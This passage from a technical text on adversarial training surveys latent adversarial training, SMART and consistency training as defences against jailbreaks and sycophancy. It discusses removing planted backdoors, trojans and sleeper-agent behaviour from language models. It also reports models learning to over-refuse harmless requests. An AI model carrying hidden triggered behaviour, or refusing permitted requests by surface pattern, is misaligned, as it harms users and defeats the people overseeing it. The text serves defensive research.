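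Terzi and colleagues measured the overall size of the weights. Their formula for a linear two-class model suggests that Euclidean adversarial training should make the weights smaller, but in their deep networks this happened only at radii above 1. Below that, the networks must have gained their robustness in some other way. We can't tell from the size of the weights whether the slopes changed, because scaling one layer up and the next one down, for example, can change the total weight norm without changing the network's output.

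## Does the constraint reach beyond the perturbations used in training?

Adversarial training evaluates a network only inside small balls around its training inputs, and these balls fill very little of the input space. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a variance of about 0.06, two unrelated images are typically 19 apart in Euclidean distance, whereas a maximum-norm perturbation of 8/255 is at most 1.7 long. Most new images therefore lie outside all of these balls. The objective doesn't constrain the network there, so robustness on new images depends on how well the network generalises.

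### From training images to test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the average size of the input gradient while training networks with PGD on CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. The gap between the two widened in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, which is how gradients scale in an untrained network. They suggest that, away from the training points, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

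With a linear classifier, one change to the weights can move the two averages in opposite directions. Suppose the margin is 3 on every training image and on 90% of test images, and −3 on the remaining 10%. Training then doubles the weights w. The table gives gradient norms as multiples of the original ‖w‖∗.

| Quantity | Before doubling | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, training images | 0.047 | 0.005 |
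| Gradient norm, test images | 0.138 | 0.204 |
| Cross-entropy, test images | 0.349 | 0.602 |
| Error rate, test images | 10% | 10% |

The gradient shrinks on confident correct answers and doubles on confident wrong ones, and the model gives wrong answers only on the test set. This can't fully explain the gap between the training and test sets, because it wouldn't make the gap grow with the number of inputs.

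The effect of adversarial training reaches test images to some extent. In the networks that Roth and colleagues trained adversarially, fewer ReLUs switched on or off near test images, so the regions in which the network is exactly linear were larger. The largest singular value of the Jacobian also stayed low farther from a test image, whereas it rose in an ordinarily trained network. But the linear regions around random points in the input space were no larger than after ordinary training.

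These findings are compatible with the growing test gradients, because Roth and colleagues compared different networks on the same test images, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared each network's behaviour on training and test images. An adversarially trained network can be much flatter than an ordinary one around test images and still be much steeper there than around its own training images. Random points look like static, so they are an extreme case. Neither study covers more practical intermediate cases, such as photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

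Limiting the network's slope at every input would automatically cover test images, as Roth and colleagues point out, but the global penalty they tried gave little protection.

### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on new images declines late in training while the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed a related pattern, in which the error on clean test images fell throughout training but the cross-entropy on them rose from about epoch 40. The damage done by attacks closely followed the cross-entropy, so stopping early acted as a defence. The last few points of clean accuracy came with much larger gradients.

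Cross-entropy can rise without more attacks succeeding. In the linear example it rose by 73% while the decision boundary stayed in place. Accuracy under attack falls only if the boundary moves closer to some of the test images. This happens in practice, for example in the TRADES network of Kuang and colleagues, which lost 2.6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints.

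More training data is the obvious remedy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues link their train-test gap to a 2018 argument by Schmidt and colleagues that robust generalisation requires more data than ordinary generalisation. The extra images can be unlabelled, because a penalty on output changes doesn't need labels, or a generative model trained on the original images can produce them.

Additional images probably help less by filling the gaps between the balls than by preventing the network from satisfying the penalty by treating each training image as a special case. If images varied along 25 independent directions (an invented figure), a hundred times as many would bring the nearest training image only about 17% closer to a new one. If the main benefit is instead that the network can't treat images as special cases, generated images should help only as far as they vary in the ways real ones do.

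### Other kinds of perturbation

Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in another, but often very little. A network that withstands every maximum-norm perturbation of 8/255 also withstands every Euclidean perturbation of length 8/255, or 0.031, because a perturbation of that length cannot change any pixel by more than 8/255. This guarantee does not extend to a Euclidean radius of 0.5, which is about 16 times as large, so any robustness at that radius depends on the particular network.

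There is some evidence that the constraint reaches beyond the perturbations used in training when their radius is small. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that penalising the 1-norm or the Euclidean norm of the gradient gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The two norms were nearly proportional across their networks, so reducing one reduced the other. They explain this proportionality by supposing that the gradient's coordinates behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance. If these are normally distributed, the 1-norm is about √(2d/π) times the Euclidean norm, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this ratio is about 44.

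The proportionality fails if the gradient is concentrated on a few input values. A gradient with a slope of 10 at a single value and one with the same total slope spread evenly over all 3,072 values both have a 1-norm of 10, so training against small maximum-norm attacks penalises them equally. Their Euclidean norms are 10 and 0.18, so a small Euclidean attack has 55 times the effect in the first case.

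Other attacks don't fit any simple norm. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch with norm-limited pixel perturbations, then tested it on 18 types of attack not used in training. Most checkpoints from most runs were less robust to these attacks than the network had been before fine-tuning. Some were more robust, and Casper and colleagues note that the group who designed the attacks had found such training could help. One epoch of fine-tuning may also have different effects from adversarial training from scratch. Still, the results show that training against one type of perturbation can reduce robustness to another.

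Perturbing a hidden layer improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to the 18 attacks by 68% more than perturbing the pixels did, as measured by the area under the trade-off curve.

### Continuous perturbations of discrete text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't change by a small amount, and the choice of token has no gradient, so PGD can't search over text directly. But the model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and the computation after that is continuous. Adversarial training for language models therefore usually perturbs the embeddings or the hidden states computed from them.

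Any point in a perturbation ball around an image is also an image, provided its pixel values stay in range. A perturbed word embedding usually corresponds to no token, and the embedding of a different word may lie well outside the ball. Training on perturbed embeddings can therefore protect the model against many inputs that no text could produce, without protecting it against the substitution of a single word.

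### A smoothness penalty for fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a large pretrained model on a small dataset, it can easily overfit. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, try to prevent this with a penalty on output changes much like that of virtual adversarial training. They minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x,y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\big]$$

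where x is the sequence of embeddings and p and p′ are the outputs on the clean and perturbed embeddings. Adding both directions of the divergence removes the choice of which output comes first. For regression tasks, they replace the divergence with the squared difference between the outputs.

Each update starts by adding random noise with standard deviation 10⁻⁵ to the embeddings. The algorithm then takes one gradient step to increase the divergence and clips every coordinate's change to the radius ε = 10⁻⁵. Before clipping, the step moves the coordinate with the steepest slope by 10⁻³, a hundred times the radius. Any coordinate whose slope is more than a few per cent of the steepest therefore changes by the full radius, so the search is almost a one-step sign attack on the divergence. The algorithm then updates the weights to reduce the loss and the penalty together.

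A second term uses the same symmetric divergence to limit how far the model's outputs on clean text move from those that a running average of its earlier weights gives for the same text. The first term instead compares the model's outputs on two inputs under the same weights.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The table gives scores on five of these tasks for BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters. MRPC scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

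| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without the smoothness penalty | Without the limit on updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The gain is largest on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples. Averaged over the five tasks, SMART gains 2.4 points, the smoothness penalty alone 2.3 and the limit on updates alone 1.9. Each term alone gives most of the benefit, so it is hard to credit the gain to adversarial perturbations. The ablation doesn't include a version with random perturbations, which would have helped to isolate their effect.

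The tiny radius also makes the penalty small. Suppose a two-class model gives each class probability 0.5, and the slopes of its logit difference add up to 1,000 over all embedding coordinates. The worst perturbation then changes the logit difference by 0.01, and the symmetric divergence is 0.000025. Even with λ = 5, the largest coefficient tested, the penalty matters only where the slopes are much larger than this.

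Some of the benefit extends beyond the training data. With SMART, accuracy on MNLI rose by 1.1 points on text from the same sources as the training set and by 1.6 points on text from other sources. Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on ANLI, an adversarial dataset with three rounds of questions. A larger model, RoBERTa, trained with SMART on ANLI and three other datasets, scored 57.1% on the ANLI test set, compared with 53.7% in an earlier report of ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from the third round, and the score on the first round fell slightly. Because the training data included ANLI, this is evidence of better generalisation from adversarial questions, but not of robustness to an unseen type of attack.

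### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation inside the model. The usual place is the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Write f for the part of the model that computes the hidden states and g for the rest. Each training example has a prompt x, a harmless response y and a harmful response ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

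$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

Since each loss is minus the log of a response's probability, the difference is the log of the ratio of the harmful response's probability to the harmless one's. The perturbation raises this ratio and training lowers it. In that paper the radius is 6.0, and the search takes 16 steps at the embeddings and three later layers.

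Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed this targeted form in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

1. Compute the hidden states for a prompt that asks for something harmful.
2. Use PGD to find changes to these states that make the harmful response more likely. The changes apply only to the prompt's tokens, at four layers spread through the model, and each layer has its own Euclidean limit.
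3. With the changes in place, update the weights to make the harmless response more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, or penalise the KL divergence from the original model on them, so that the model stays useful.

Without the fourth step, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything, much as a network can satisfy a pure output penalty by giving the same answer to every input.

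Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B under six kinds of test, including plain harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | MMLU | Average success of the six | Most successful of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 19.6 | 48.8 |
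| Refusal training | 63.9 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 61.3 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

None of these tests perturbs hidden states, so the protection carried over from continuous perturbations to real text. The training lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The true success rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their automatic grader sometimes counted attempts that mostly failed as successes. They still found prompts that worked when they tested the Llama 3 models by hand. The last row combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latent ones.

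On all but one measure, the combined method did at least as well on Llama 2 7B as an earlier method that trains on adversarial text, and it used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Untargeted perturbations, which push the model away from the harmless response without aiming for a particular harmful one, worked about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

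### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, drop the inner search. They pair each clean prompt with a wrapped one, which adds text to the same request that should make no difference, such as a jailbreak or a remark that the user favours a wrong answer. They then train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one.

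In the token version, introduced in earlier work, the model answers the clean prompt and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, using cross-entropy loss on the answer's tokens. Apart from example filtering, this amounts to the output-divergence penalty with a fixed teacher, as in adversarial distillation. The teacher is the original model answering the clean prompt, and the perturbations come from a prepared list instead of a search for the worst case.

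The activation version penalises the squared distance between the residual streams on the two prompts, averaged over layers. It compares them only at the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge.

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in their clean form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They tested on different requests, using both jailbreaks from training and new ones. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages. It includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. The two right-hand columns cover harmless requests that look harmful.

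| Training | ClearHarm: harmful answers | WildguardTest: harmful answers | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Token consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

Token consistency almost eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. It had evidently learned to refuse some requests because of how they looked. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this over-refusal to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would reduce it. The results pool familiar and new jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much of the protection extends to the new ones.

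Token training and activation training did about equally well against sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after token training and 80.1% after activation training.

In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, token training moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, so constraining the outputs did not constrain the hidden states. Activation training, in turn, barely reduced the cross-entropy. Two penalties can therefore produce similar behaviour through quite different changes inside the network.

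The activation penalty also achieved much less than full consistency could. Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. Copying raised the model's resistance to sycophancy from 49% to 86%, but training with the penalty raised it only to 64%. Part of the difference may be because the copying covered every position in the prompt, while the training covered only the shared ending.

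### Can adversarial training remove unwanted behaviour?

A model may have failures that no developer has seen. One example is a backdoor (or trojan), a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If developers don't know the trigger, they can't include it in the training data, and there are too many possible texts to search for it exhaustively.

Supporters of latent adversarial training argue that it can avoid this problem. According to Casper and colleagues, a model's hidden states represent concepts more compactly than its inputs do, so a failure that is hard to trigger with text may be easy to trigger by perturbing the hidden states. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale for training Llama 2 7B with perturbations at its fourth layer.

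The argument can be made exact. Let x be an ordinary prompt and x* a version with the trigger, and suppose that their hidden states differ by at most ε. Then

$$L\big(g(f(x^*)),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A low worst-case loss around the ordinary prompt therefore guarantees a low loss on the triggered one, even if the trigger is unknown. But checking the condition requires knowing the trigger. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. A trigger that adds tokens also adds hidden states that x doesn't have, so the inequality strictly covers only triggers that replace tokens. PGD may also fail to find the maximum loss.

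Critics object that a penalty on a chosen set of perturbations guarantees nothing outside that set. They also worry that adversarial training mainly fixes the errors that developers can find. Suppose a model has 50 ways of failing and the developers' search can detect 40. If training fixes exactly those 40, repeating the search finds nothing, and the model wrongly appears safe although ten failures remain. Whether training on the 40 also fixes some of the other ten depends on whether they share a cause, which has to be tested experimentally.

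The best evidence for the supporters comes from five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret keyword made each model give harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO, with and without latent perturbations, to fine-tune the models to prefer harmless responses. They never showed the models the keyword. The table gives average safety scores, assigned by a separate rating model, for four of the five models when the keyword is present. Higher scores are safer.

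| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while adding latent perturbations removed it. The perturbations had little effect on scores without the keyword, though one model scored 3.1 with them instead of 3.6. This is a strong result for unknown triggers, but Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and used a dataset of harmful text to aim the perturbations at it.

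Casper and colleagues tested a harder case by planting eight trojans in Llama 2 7B, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsensical string. They then trained the model only on desirable text, which contained neither the triggers nor the unwanted responses. Latent perturbations removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations with one dataset, but embedding perturbations did better with another, although the trojans were the same. Under some settings, training with latent, embedding or even random perturbations made a trojan stronger. On images, latent perturbations had a 68% advantage over pixel perturbations at removing trojans triggered by a patch, but only a 1.5% advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the image.

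An earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They built a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves harmfully when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour. It seems premature for Sheshadri and colleagues to suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, because their backdoors led to a familiar kind of harmful answer and their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

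It is also unclear whether the training removes a harmful ability or only makes it harder to reach. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent perturbations to help models unlearn hazardous knowledge, then briefly retrained the models on a tiny sample of the forgotten material. Retraining restored on average 59.9% of the lost performance in these models, compared with 74.7% in models that had unlearned without the perturbations. The perturbations made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still there. They say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuits responsible for unwanted behaviour.

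The 2025 work on consistency training avoids choosing a radius but depends even more on what developers anticipate, because they choose the clean prompts, the text that wraps them and the filters that select good behaviour. Irpan and colleagues warn that without such filters, the method could make a model consistently unsafe, because it relies on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt. Training would not correct a hidden behaviour that none of the chosen wrappers triggers.

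Developers therefore have reasonable grounds to use latent adversarial training when they know which behaviour to prevent but not what triggers it. Their grounds are much weaker when they don't know the behaviour. In a more demanding test, one team would plant several kinds of hidden behaviour in a large model, and a second team would train the model without knowing the behaviours or their triggers. The first team would then measure which behaviours remained and whether the training had strengthened any of them.
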